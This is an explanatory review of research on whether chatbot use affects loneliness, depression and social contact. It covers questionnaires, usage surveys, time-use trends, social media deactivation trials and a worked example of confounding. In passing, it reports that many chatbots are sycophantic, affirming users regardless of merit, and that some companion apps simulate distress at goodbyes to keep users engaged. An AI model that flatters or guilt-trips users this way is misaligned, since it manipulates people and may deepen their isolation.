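# Whether AI use harms users' mental health and social lives

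## The question, the measures and the ways AI use could help or harm

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The chatbots in wide use today run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to produce fluent replies on almost any subject. Most people first encountered them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have many uses, mostly practical. Companion chatbots such as Replika and Character.AI offer company, role-play or emotional support, usually through a character with a name and a personality. The two categories overlap, because many people also confide in general-purpose assistants.

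As AI use spread, psychologists, parents and lawmakers began to ask whether heavy use makes people lonelier, more distressed, less sociable or less confident in their own creativity. But a chatbot may also comfort someone who has nobody to talk to, or save people time that they can spend with friends. Studies have found both harms and benefits, and some seem to conflict only because they measure different things.

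### Four outcomes that can move separately

Mental health symptoms are signs of distress or disorder, such as low mood, anxiety, poor sleep or thoughts of self-harm. Loneliness is the distressing feeling of having less social contact, or poorer contact, than one wants, so even a person with a dozen friends can be lonely. Actual contact with people means how many people someone sees or speaks to, how often and for how long. Social isolation is having little of this contact, whether or not the person minds. Creative self-concept is what people believe about themselves as creators. It includes creative self-efficacy, the belief that one can produce creative work, and creative identity, how much being creative is part of a person's sense of who they are.

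Suppose a student starts taking her problem sets to a chatbot instead of working through them with two classmates, and so spends four fewer hours a week with other people. If she found those sessions tiring and has other friends, she may feel no lonelier, and her mood may improve as her marks rise. Her roommate may see his friends as often as before and still grow lonelier, because he has come to find them poor listeners. A study that measured only contact with people, only loneliness or only symptoms such as low mood would miss most of what happened to either student.

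Researchers often group the outcomes differently. *Human 2.0?* (Vannoy, Cadieux and Lyubomirsky, 2026), a review of research on AI and well-being, counts lower loneliness, anxiety and depression as parts of well-being, and treats closeness, trust and communication separately, as social connection. This grouping is reasonable for a broad survey, but it means a claim that AI "improves well-being" can rest on a fall in anxiety alone.

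### What the questionnaires measure

Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires. One of the most common for loneliness is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles introduced in the 1970s. Its third version, from 1996, has 20 questions, such as how often the person lacks companionship or feels part of a group of friends. Answers are scored from 1 (never) to 4 (always), with the scoring reversed for positive questions, so totals run from 20 to 80 and a higher total means more loneliness. There is no agreed score above which a person counts as lonely. Many studies use shorter versions with eight or three questions, and their raw totals can't be compared with those of the full scale.

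The PHQ-9, or Patient Health Questionnaire, measures depression. People rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, including little interest in doing things, trouble sleeping and thoughts of being better off dead. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. Clinicians conventionally treat 5 to 9 as mild depression, 10 to 14 as moderate, 15 to 19 as moderately severe and 20 or more as severe. A score of 10 or more is not a diagnosis, but it is a common threshold for a proper assessment.

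Many researchers measure social ties with the Lubben Social Network Scale, originally a tool for spotting isolated older people. The six-question version asks how many relatives, and then how many friends, the person sees or hears from at least once a month, could call on for help, and feels able to talk to about private matters. Each answer scores 0 to 5, and a total below 12 out of 30 suggests a risk of isolation. Four of the six questions are therefore about the support available to someone rather than how often they are in contact with others. That support changes slowly, so a person could halve the time they spend with friends during a two-week study and still get the same Lubben score. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treated the scale as a measure of social support, and also asked participants on most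 days how many people they had interacted with and how long they had spent socialising.

Measures of attachment to the chatbot itself are newer and less settled. Emotional dependence means needing a chatbot for comfort and being distressed at the prospect of losing it, and the scales for it generally adapt questions that psychologists wrote about human partners. Scales of problematic use draw on research into excessive internet use and gaming, and cover failed attempts to cut down, constant preoccupation, and neglect of work or other people. None of these scales has a clinical threshold comparable to the PHQ-9's. A strong bond is also not necessarily a symptom. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of companion chatbots show the recognised signs of attachment, including seeking closeness, turning to the chatbot for comfort and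 grieving its loss, and that such attachment can do people good. A high score shows that the chatbot matters to someone, but one of the other measures is needed to establish whether that person is worse off.

### How many people use AI, and for what

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team of OpenAI staff and academic economists, reported in the working paper *How People Use ChatGPT* that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. OpenAI's summary of this research, *How people are using ChatGPT*, gave a figure of 700 million weekly users. In 2026 an OpenAI manager said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion active users, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*.

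The best figures on individuals come from the United States. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults that February, 49% said they use chatbots, 24% said they use them daily and 4% described their use as almost constant. In 2024, in answer to a slightly different question, 33% had reported ever using one. The most common uses in 2026 were searching for information (42% of all adults) and work tasks (38% of those with jobs). A quarter of adults used chatbots for fun, a fifth for medical advice, 10% for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Adults under 30 were more likely to use them for emotional support, at one in five, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

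*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent used chatbots, and about three in ten did so daily. Fifty-seven per cent had used them to look for information, 54% to get help with schoolwork, 16% to have casual conversations and 12% to seek emotional support or advice.

Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions*, a risk assessment by an American group that advises families on media, gives a much higher figure. It reports that 72% of teenagers have tried an AI companion and 52% use one regularly. According to De Freitas's summary of the underlying survey of 1,060 teenagers in spring 2025, "regularly" means at least a few times a month, and 13% used companions daily. Many respondents probably counted ordinary assistants as companions, because 72% is more than the share of teenagers McClain and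 colleagues found using any chatbot a few months later. Only 3% of adults told Pew Research Center that they use Character.AI.

Records of actual conversations suggest that emotional use is rarer still. Chatterji and colleagues had software sort ChatGPT messages by topic. Across more than 1.1 million conversations, in the breakdown that Zhao and colleagues quote, the biggest categories were practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%). Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. (OpenAI's summary gives the size of the dataset as 1.5 million conversations.)

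Some 10% of adults, or about a fifth of those who use chatbots, look to them for emotional support, yet the subject takes up only 1.9% of messages. The figures differ mostly because the first counts people and the second counts messages. Suppose 100 users send 100 messages each, and ten of them each devote 20 messages to personal troubles while the rest never raise the subject. Then 10% of users seek support, but only 200 of the 10,000 messages, or 2%, are personal. The gap can appear within a single group of people. Only 20.2% of the ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues recruited said they had never used AI socially, yet relationships and personal reflection accounted for just 3.2% of the conversations collected from them.

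The way studies classify conversations widens the gap. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that emotional support often arises in the middle of a task, as when a worker who wants help with a tense email starts to vent about the colleague who will receive it. The system behind the 1.9% figure assigns each message only one of 24 topics, so it may well count such an exchange as writing. By contrast, the coding instructions in *Living with AI Companions* (2026) let one person's description of their chatbot count as productive, entertaining and relational at once. Fixed lists of topics can also hide what people do. A later study with the same title as the OpenAI paper, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that personal matters accounted for between 55% (Nigeria) and 64% (Brazil) of conversations across India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. According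 to its abstract, when the researchers derived topics from the text of 202,590 conversations instead of using the standard 24, health and wellness was the largest theme in two of the four countries. Self-reflection stood out in Brazil.

Surveys also have faults. People forget, some are embarrassed, and a question about whether someone has "ever" done something counts a single occasion the same as a nightly habit. Logs from a single assistant leave out Replika and Character.AI. The share of people better indicates how many could be affected, while the share of messages better indicates what an ordinary session is like. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) tracks both the percentage of participants who ever treat ChatGPT as a companion and the number of exchanges each devotes to companionship. Advice and assistance dominate, but companion use is growing and happens mostly by voice.

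### How AI use could change people's social lives

The oldest worry is displacement, meaning that AI use replaces contact with people, either by taking up time or by meeting a need that people would have met. In the 1990s, researchers raised the same concern about time spent on the internet. Time with a chatbot may replace time with friends, but it may also replace television or web browsing. Common Sense Media reports that 80% of teenagers who use AI companions still spend more time with real friends than with AI. This is reassuring, but it does not show whether their time with friends has shrunk.

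Displacement through needs can happen even when AI use takes hardly any time. Zhao and colleagues point out that people used to ask one another for much of what they now ask an assistant. For example, someone might spend ten seconds asking a chatbot how to bleed a radiator instead of calling a brother-in-law, and that call might have lasted half an hour and ended with an invitation. On this account, even purely practical use can reduce social contact.

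Human company may also come to seem harder than talking to a chatbot, which answers at once, at any hour, and never needs comforting in return. Many chatbots are also sycophantic, meaning they tend to affirm the user's views and choices whether or not they should. Shi and colleagues describe the likely result as path dependence, in which each good experience with AI makes it the more natural choice next time and makes a distracted or disagreeing friend less appealing. Experiments that vary how sycophantic a chatbot is can test this.

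Research on addiction suggests another possibility, because people can want something without enjoying it. A user might want to talk to a chatbot more each week while enjoying it less, and one experiment on relationship-seeking AI looked for this pattern. De Freitas adds that leaving can also be hard because some companion apps simulate distress when the user says goodbye, which appeals to the user's wish to look after someone as well as their wish for comfort. If he is right, guilt about leaving should predict withdrawal from other people even among users who are equally attached to the chatbot.

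The simplest way AI use could help is by comforting people. Users report relief, which De Freitas attributes to "feeling heard" and describes as temporary. AI could also help shy people by letting them practise difficult conversations where mistakes have no consequences. In one experiment that Vannoy and colleagues review, students discussed either good social interactions or breathing exercises with an AI, and the first group reported more contact with people the next day. AI may also save people time, some of which they then spend with friends.

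| Mechanism | Pattern to expect if it operates |
|---|---|
| Lost time | Hours with people fall as hours with AI rise, whatever people use it for, and the heaviest users lose most |
| Lost occasions to ask for help | People put fewer questions to friends, relatives and colleagues, even when their AI use is brief and practical |
| Human company seeming harder | People first rate human conversation as more tiring or less satisfying, and see less of others afterwards |
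| Wanting more, enjoying less | Over weeks, enjoyment of each session drops while the urge to return persists or grows |
| Comfort | Loneliness and low mood ease soon after a conversation, most among people with little other support |
| Rehearsal of social skills | Confidence and contact with people rise after practice, and the gain outlasts access to the chatbot |
| Time saved for friends | Hours spent on work and chores fall and hours with friends rise; losing AI reverses both |

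Several of these effects can occur in one person, and they can cancel out. Someone may save an hour on a report and spend it with friends, but lose four short conversations with colleagues. AI use may therefore have affected people even if a study finds no average change in loneliness. Measuring daily use can help distinguish these effects, because lost time should grow with minutes of use, while lost chances to talk depend more on which questions a person has stopped asking other people.

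Researchers have tested some of these ideas much better than others. Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, graded the evidence in 58 sources published up to January 2026. They judged it strongest for therapeutic chatbots, which take users through a structured mental health programme, but only for short-term relief of symptoms in some settings. They found that evidence for a lasting reduction in loneliness from companion chatbots was still emerging, and they listed displacement among risks that were partly reported and partly hypothetical. Good results from therapeutic chatbots are a poor guide to the effects of using a companion chatbot such as Replika every night for a year.

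### Why comparing users with non-users does not show cause

Suppose a survey finds that daily chatbot users are lonelier than people who never use one. Chatbots may have made them lonely, or loneliness may have led them to use chatbots, which is called reverse causation. A third factor may also cause both, which is called confounding. For example, someone who moves to a new city for a job that involves using AI every day may know few people there, and would be lonelier than average with or without a chatbot. Researchers can adjust only for factors they have measured, such as age, income or earlier loneliness. Confounding can also make AI look better than it is. If outgoing people with good jobs start using AI first, users will look healthier than non-users even if AI has no effect on their health.

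Asking users to judge the effects themselves does not solve the problem. In the Pew Research Center survey, 6% of adults said chatbots help their relationships, 7% said chatbots hurt their relationships and 35% said neither. To answer accurately, people would have to know what their relationships would have been like if they had never used a chatbot.

Random assignment provides that missing comparison. Researchers use chance to decide which volunteers use a chatbot, or which ones give one up. With enough participants, the two groups will have similar shares of people who are lonely, busy or have recently moved, and will also be similar in ways nobody thought to measure. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance can explain, the assignment must have caused the difference.

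A trial's result depends on how the researchers carried out the assignment. Using a chatbot may be better for people than fifteen minutes of doing nothing but worse than a phone call, so the choice of comparison matters a great deal. Participants know which group they are in and may give the answers they think the researchers want. Few trials last longer than a month, so they may miss slower changes, such as a friendship fading.

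Attrition can also make randomised groups less alike if the people who drop out differ from those who stay. Zhao and colleagues ran a deactivation experiment, a trial that randomly assigns existing users to give up a technology for a time. Of those assigned to two weeks without AI assistants, 85.9% completed the final survey, compared with 74.3% of those assigned to a single day. If the people who left the one-day group were less lonely than those who stayed, that group would look lonelier than it was, and giving up AI would look more helpful than it is. Statistical methods can correct for this, but they are limited by what the researchers know about the people who left.

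### Reading the size of an effect

Questionnaires have different ranges, so researchers usually express effects in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how spread out scores are in a group. When scores form a bell curve, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average. On the full UCLA scale, which runs from 20 to 80, the SD among students is roughly 10 points, so an effect of 0.10 SD is about one point.

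If 100 people were lined up from least to most lonely, the person in the middle would be at the 50th percentile. A fall in loneliness of 0.10 SD would move that person past about four people, to about the 46th percentile, a change few people would notice in themselves. A fall of 0.5 SD would move them to about the 31st.

Different patterns of individual change can produce the same average. An average fall of 0.10 SD in loneliness could mean that everyone improved by a tenth of an SD, or that one person in ten improved by a whole SD and the other nine didn't change. A small shift in the average can also noticeably change how many people are at the extremes. If everyone's loneliness rose by 0.10 SD, the typical person would hardly feel it, but the share of people above a level that only 5% used to exceed would rise to about 6%. In a population of a hundred million, that is roughly a million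 more people in serious difficulty.

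## Falling time with other people and the effects of social media before chatbots

People in the United States and Britain were spending less time with others well before chatbots arrived. The best evidence comes from time-use surveys, in which people report each activity in a whole day, how long it lasted and usually who was with them. In the American Time Use Survey, interviewers phone a random sample of people aged 15 and over and ask about the previous day, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. They record only the main activity, so dinner with friends counts as eating. Phone calls and e-mail have their own category, so "socializing and communicating" mostly covers face-to-face visits, conversations and parties.

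### How far socialising fell, and when

Americans spent an average of 44 minutes a day socialising in 2007, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2008). The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2022) reported averages of 41 minutes for 2015 and 34 for 2021. The average was still 34 minutes in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November that year, and the average for 2025 was 35 minutes, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). The whole fall in the national average happened before people had AI chatbots, so chatbots cannot have caused it.

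Socialising has stayed flat since 2022, but that doesn't fully rule out an effect from AI. The pandemic was still keeping people apart in 2021 and part of 2022, so socialising might have recovered further if nothing else had changed.

People seem to have reduced how often they socialise more than how long they spend doing it. On an average day, 38% of Americans socialised in 2015 and 30% in 2025. Dividing the average time spent socialising by these shares gives about 108 minutes per person who socialised in 2015 and 117 minutes in 2025.

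The next table shows minutes of socialising per day by age, from the same survey. The Bureau published the 2007 figures by age only as separate weekday and weekend figures, so the first column is an average of the two, weighted five to two.

| Age | 2007 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 56 | 31 | 38 |
| 20–24 | 49 | 45 | 31 |
| 25–34 | 44 | 32 | 35 |
| 35–44 | 40 | 37 | 35 |
| 45–54 | 40 | 31 | 34 |
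| 55–64 | 36 | 30 | 40 |
| 65–74 | 46 | 35 | 33 |
| 75 and over | 44 | 32 | 34 |

The drop among people aged 20 to 24 after 2022 looks like the sort of thing AI might do, since young adults are keen users. But teenagers moved the other way over the same three years, and they use chatbots heavily too. With about 6,100 interviews in 2025 spread over eight age groups, and one day per person, a few unusual weekends can shift a group's average by several minutes. The two youngest groups together averaged about 38 minutes in 2022 and 35 in 2025. Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, puts the same combined group at an hour a day twenty years earlier, so most of its decline also came before ChatGPT. (The 2025 figures have a gap as well: a government shutdown stopped the interviews for six weeks that autumn.)

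The share of time Americans spent alone also rose, mostly before the pandemic. Atalay (2024) calculated that it was 43.5% in 2003, 48.7% in 2019, 50.7% in 2020 and 49.7% in 2022.

Some of the fall in time with other people could reflect an ageing population, because older people spend more time alone. Peng and Bauldry (2025), in *In-person social isolation in the age of smartphones*, tried to separate the effects of age, birth year and calendar year in 240,576 diaries from 2003 to 2022. Data alone can't separate these effects, because a person's age is always the calendar year minus the birth year. They therefore assumed that people are least often alone at about 35, which earlier research supports. Under that assumption, and apart from the effects of age and birth year, non-work time alone rose over the period by 42 minutes a day for women and 25 for men, with a faster rise from the mid-2010s.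 The timing fits the spread of smartphones but doesn't show that they caused the rise. Differences by age were much bigger. Women of 79 spent about 160 minutes a day more alone than women of 35.

Society Today's *A Comprehensive Look at Two Decades of Social Isolation in America (2003-2022)* describes an analysis of the American diaries by a researcher named Roth, which found little increase in how many people were physically isolated, apart from during the pandemic. This is consistent with a fall in the average time spent with other people. If most people see friends for ten minutes less, the average falls, but few of them end up with no company at all. More time alone also doesn't necessarily make people lonelier. *Have Middle-Aged and Older Americans Become Lonelier?* found that loneliness fell in those age groups between 1998 and 2018, while time alone was rising in the country as a whole.

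Britain's decline goes back further. *The politics of free time* (Chakelian, 2023) describes a four-decade fall in socialising from 1974, when hardly anyone had a computer at home. The Office for National Statistics (2017) found that time spent socialising fell 12.7% between 2000 and 2015, to about six hours a week. WARC, a marketing research company, reported official figures showing that it fell by 27 minutes a day among eighteen-year-olds over roughly the same period.

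More recent British diaries show young adults spending more time alone and older people spending less. *All by myself* (Pandya, 2026) compares diaries from 2014–15 with diaries from March 2023, only four months after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, men aged 18 to 29 spent about two hours more alone each day, for a total of roughly six and a half waking hours. Women of that age spent an hour and a half more alone, while women over 60 and men over 70 spent one to one and a half hours less.

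Pandya found that paid work had grown more than any other solitary activity, including screen use. During office hours, the share of people aged 18 to 69 who were working alone rose from about 5% to between 12% and 15%, and working from home accounted for two thirds of the extra solitary working time. The rise in living alone explained only a tenth of young people's extra time alone. Screens may play a larger role than the diaries show, because diaries undercount phone use, which people often combine with eating or travelling. Working from home could nonetheless confound research that compares AI users with non-users.

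### The Internet paradox

Researchers have raised an alarm about a new technology before, and later revised it. In 1995 and 1996, a team at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and internet access, logged their use, and surveyed them before and after. Kraut, Patterson and colleagues' *Internet paradox* (1998) covered 169 people in 73 households during their first one to two years online. Heavier users talked less with their families, saw their social circles shrink, and became lonelier and more depressed. The paradox was that they used the internet mainly to communicate, which is usually good for people.

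In *Internet Evolution and Social Impact*, Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues (2001) analysed a third survey, from February 1998, of 208 members of the original families. Depressive symptoms, which had risen with internet use in the first period, fell with greater use in the second. The link with loneliness disappeared, and only stress continued to rise with use. A journal version, *Internet Paradox Revisited*, followed in 2002.

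The harm may have faded because both the internet and its users changed. In 1995 few of these people's friends and relatives were online, so they often spent their time on the internet with strangers. By 1998 more of their friends had joined, the internet had more to offer, and the families had years of practice using it. Kiesler and colleagues point out that following the same people cannot separate changes in the users from changes in the internet. The families had also started with unusually strong social ties, so they had more social connection to lose than most people.

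A second study, of 446 people in households that had just bought a computer or a television, found mostly good results over a year. Heavier internet users gained larger social circles and spent more time face to face with family and friends, although their stress rose slightly. Across the sample, the only home activity that declined was watching television. However, more internet use was associated with falling loneliness among extraverts but rising loneliness among introverts, which gives less reason to hope that a new technology will mainly help people who lack company.

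This second study was also meant to be a randomized experiment. The researchers offered free internet access to a random half of the computer buyers and gave the others $225. Within six months, 84% of those given money had got online anyway, compared with 94% of those offered free access, so there was almost no difference in access left to study. Researchers who try to keep a comparison group away from chatbots in 2026 face the same problem.

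The episode is a good reason to distrust any single result from people's first year with a technology, whether it shows harm or benefit. But it does not show that early harm always fades. The internet became better for people's social lives partly because their friends joined it, whereas a chatbot does not become better company when a user's friends start using one.

### Experiments that took social media or mobile internet away

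Researchers have tested the effects of social media much more rigorously than those of the 1990s internet, by paying people to leave it. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) recruited Facebook users before the 2018 American midterm elections. About 1,700 of them were willing to deactivate their accounts for four weeks for $102 or less, and the researchers randomly selected which of them would do so. Deactivation freed about an hour a day. People spent some of it with family and friends and some of it watching television alone, which is direct evidence that Facebook had displaced a little face-to-face contact. An index of well-being rose by 0.09 SD. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety clearly improved, but there was no clear improvement in loneliness.

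In 2020, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on a far larger experiment. It had over 35,000 participants, according to Northeastern Global News' *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being*. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues' *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* compared users who deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the presidential election with users who did so for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

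The effects are small. If one week away does some lasting good, the comparison group benefited too, and the true effect is larger. The weeks before an election may also be an unusually unpleasant time to be on Facebook, in which case leaving would help less at other times. The Facebook effect seemed to come mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25, but this was an exploratory analysis, in which some subgroups will stand out by chance.

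One person quitting also doesn't change how everyone else uses social media. A student who quits Instagram while her friends stay on it may miss invitations and so gain less than she would if they all quit together.

Blocking all internet access on phones had a much bigger effect. In a 2025 trial, Noah Castelo and colleagues asked 467 smartphone owners to install an app that did this for two weeks. They could still call, text and go online on a computer. One group used the app for the first two weeks and the other for the next two, so each served as a comparison for the other. Mental health and well-being improved by about half a standard deviation, sustained attention also improved, and 91% of participants got better on at least one of the three. Participants reported spending more time seeing people in person, exercising and being outdoors.

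I would be wrong to set half an SD beside 0.06 as if only the technology differed.

Castelo's volunteers had signed up for a trial about using their phones less, knew when the block was on, and may have expected to feel better. Only about a quarter kept the block running for at least ten of the fourteen days. Blocking mobile internet also cuts off news, games, video and work e-mail, so the trial doesn't show that the benefit came from using less social media.

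### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Researchers can avoid the problem of one person leaving alone by studying Facebook's early spread. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges in stages over the next two and a half years. At first, only students at those colleges could join. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin matched the dates Facebook reached each college with a long-running survey of students' health.

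Their method, difference-in-differences, compares *changes* between groups. Suppose that 20% of students at college A report depression before Facebook arrives and 25% afterwards. At college B, which does not have Facebook yet, the share goes from 22% to 24% over the same months. The estimated effect is

(25 − 20) − (24 − 22) = 3 percentage points.

Subtracting each college's starting point removes lasting differences between the two, such as A having more anxious students. Subtracting B's change removes the effect of anything that affected both colleges equally, such as a recession. The remaining change is the effect of Facebook, provided that A and B would have followed the same trend without it. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the colleges followed the same trend before Facebook arrived. Even if they did, the estimate would be wrong if every early college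 also opened a new counselling centre in the same term that Facebook arrived.

Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges that Facebook reached at different dates. They estimated that its arrival worsened an index of student mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, which they put at about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. More students also said that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The evidence suggested that the main cause was students comparing their lives unfavourably with other people's.

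The estimate covers a whole campus gaining access at once, including students who never joined, so it includes effects on friendships and parties that a deactivation experiment misses. But the Facebook of 2004 to 2006 consisted of profile pages that students mostly read on a computer. It had no endless video and, for nearly all of that period, no news feed.

### The dispute over young people

None of these studies tested 13-year-olds, and the most heated debate is about them. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that smartphones and social media replaced a childhood of play in the early 2010s and caused much of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety that followed, especially among girls. But in 2019, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found in surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents that digital technology use accounted for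 at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

The 0.4% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, where 1 is a perfect match. Haidt replies that the figure combines television and games with social media, and boys with girls. For girls and social media alone, he puts the correlation at about 0.15 to 0.20. That is a fair objection to the average, but a larger correlation still doesn't show whether social media use harms mental health or poor mental health changes social media use. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who reviewed Haidt's book in *Nature*, argued that young people who already have mental health problems use these platforms more, or differently, and that studies following young people over time have not found the large effects he describes.

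A stronger reply from Haidt's side is that comparing individuals is the wrong test. An article on the World Economic Forum's site (2019) illustrates this with an imaginary group of friends who all join Instagram. The outgoing ones still meet up most and also post most, so a survey finds that heavy users see more of their friends, even though the whole group meets less often than before. Comparing heavy and light users would miss this harm, and so would an experiment that took one teenager offline.

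The argument is sound but incomplete, and the college study gives it some support. However, it depends on trends over time for proof, and many things change at once. Odgers points to economic hardship, violence and the opioid epidemic as other possible causes of young Americans' distress. Another difficulty is that, in the British diaries, socialising was already falling decades before Instagram.

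The two camps agree on more than their public quarrel suggests. In 2022 Orben, Przybylski and colleagues reported that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged about 11 to 13 and boys aged about 14 to 15. A small average effect across all ages can therefore hide a larger effect at certain ages. On present evidence, social media slightly harms the average adult user, but its effect on a whole generation of young teenagers could be anything from small to serious.

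National age limits could narrow that range, because they remove whole groups of friends together. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. In January 2026 the government reported that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This figure measures what the companies did and is weak evidence of how teenagers feel, since one child may have had several accounts and some will have opened new ones. The ban has been in force for less than a year, so there is no settled estimate of its effect on mental health.

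### Algorithmic feeds and AI-generated video

Social media platforms used AI to choose what appeared in each user's feed long before chatbots. Studies of these feeds have mostly measured political attitudes. During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months these users spent less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not detectably change.

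In a 2025 experiment with 1,256 users of X, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested how the ranking of posts affects mood. For ten days, they used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democratic norms, and moved those posts up or down the feed. Seeing more of them made people angrier and sadder as they scrolled. A passing feeling during use is very different from depression or loneliness weeks later, but the result shows that the ranking of posts, and not just the time people spend on them, can affect how people feel.

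Feeds made entirely of AI-generated video are newer. Meta launched one called Vibes in September 2025, and OpenAI released its Sora app a few days later. Nobody has measured how such feeds affect users' well-being. Results from Facebook are a poor substitute, because the college study traced much of the harm to students comparing their lives with those of other students. Synthetic clips, such as one of a cat playing the violin, give viewers little to envy, though they can still take up an evening. A useful experiment would give one group a feed of videos made by people, another an equally engrossing feed of AI-generated videos, and a third no feed, so that researchers could separate the effect of synthetic content from the effect of endless video.

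## Surveys that compare users with non-users

Many studies of chatbots and mental health survey each person only once. These surveys can cover tens of thousands of people and show which kinds of users are doing badly, but not how those users felt before they started using AI.

### Daily use and depression in 20,847 American adults

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025. Of these, 10.3% used AI at least once a day and 54% never used it. Among daily users, 32% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which means at least moderate depression, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjusting for age, gender, education, income, race and type of neighbourhood, the researchers found that daily users had 1.29 times the odds of scoring 10 or more.

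Odds are the number of people with a condition divided by the number without it, so 29% higher odds don't mean that 29% more people are depressed. If 26 in 100 people who don't use AI daily are depressed, their odds are 26 divided by 74, or 0.35. Multiplying by 1.29 gives 0.45, which corresponds to about 31 in 100 daily users.

On average, people who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher for symptoms than people who never used it, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher (roughly 0.16 and 0.13 SD). The smaller difference among the most frequent users is not what one might expect if AI itself were causing the symptoms, but the estimates are too imprecise to show which group had more symptoms. Daily users also reported more anxiety and irritability.

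The researchers wrote in their abstract that the link held particularly among younger users, but their detailed results don't support this. The odds ratio was 1.54 at ages 45 to 64 and 1.32 at ages 25 to 44, with overlapping confidence intervals. The survey found no clear association among people aged 18 to 24 or over 64, but only 214 people in the youngest group and 155 in the oldest used AI daily, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

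Participants also said whether they used AI for work, school or personal purposes. Only personal use was associated with more symptoms, and by just 0.31 points. Since 87% of daily users reported personal use, the category probably includes uses as different as looking up recipes and confiding in a chatbot.

The researchers checked whether heavy AI users might simply be people who spend a lot of time online. They found no correlation between how often people used AI and how often they used social media, and adjusting for social media use didn't change the main result. But only a fifth of participants counted as daily social media users, which looks too low for American adults, so this check may be weaker than it seems.

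Three outside academics commented on the survey for journalists in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study*. Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, thought the correlations were too small to worry about. He added that depressed people tend to overestimate their technology use, which can make depression and use look correlated when they aren't. David Ellis of the University of Bath thought that reverse causation, or an unmeasured factor such as social isolation, was just as plausible an explanation as harm from AI. David Harley of the British Psychological Society thought the survey was well conducted. However, he found the split between personal, work and school use uninformative because it doesn't separate people who want emotional advice from people who want to improve their writing style.

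Ferguson is a little too dismissive. A gap of 0.16 SD is larger than the improvement in well-being people got from four weeks without Facebook, so it would matter if AI were the cause. Ellis's point about unmeasured causes is harder to answer.

### How loneliness could produce the whole difference

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, AI has no effect on anyone's mood. Two hundred of the adults are lonely, and of those, 20% use AI daily and 40% are depressed. Of the other 800, 8% use AI daily and 15% are depressed.

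Because AI has no effect, lonely people are equally likely to be depressed whether or not they use it daily, and so are people who aren't lonely. There are 40 lonely daily users (20% of 200), of whom 40%, or 16, are depressed. There are 64 daily users who aren't lonely (8% of 800), of whom 15%, or 9.6, are depressed. The same steps for everyone else complete the table. (The fractions of a person would disappear in a town five times the size.)

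| Group | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users, lonely | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Daily users, not lonely | 9.6 | 54.4 | 64 |
| **All daily users** | **25.6** | **78.4** | **104** |
| Others, lonely | 64 | 96 | 160 |
| Others, not lonely | 110.4 | 625.6 | 736 |
| **All others** | **174.4** | **721.6** | **896** |

The odds of depression in each group, and the ratio between them, are then:

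Daily users: 25.6 ÷ 78.4 = 0.327

Others: 174.4 ÷ 721.6 = 0.242

Odds ratio: 0.327 ÷ 0.242 = 1.35

In a hypothetical town where AI harms nobody, daily users would still have 1.35 times the odds of depression that other residents have, because 38% of daily users are lonely, compared with 18% of everyone else. That gap in depression is slightly bigger than the one Perlis and colleagues found.

If a researcher knew exactly who was lonely, they could compare lonely daily users with other lonely people. The odds of depression would be 16 to 24 for the daily users and 64 to 96 for the others, or 0.67 in both groups, so the association would disappear. But if the researcher used a short questionnaire that missed half of the lonely people at random, daily users would still have 1.25 times the odds of depression among the 900 people counted as not lonely. A study can therefore adjust for loneliness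 and still find a link that AI did not cause.

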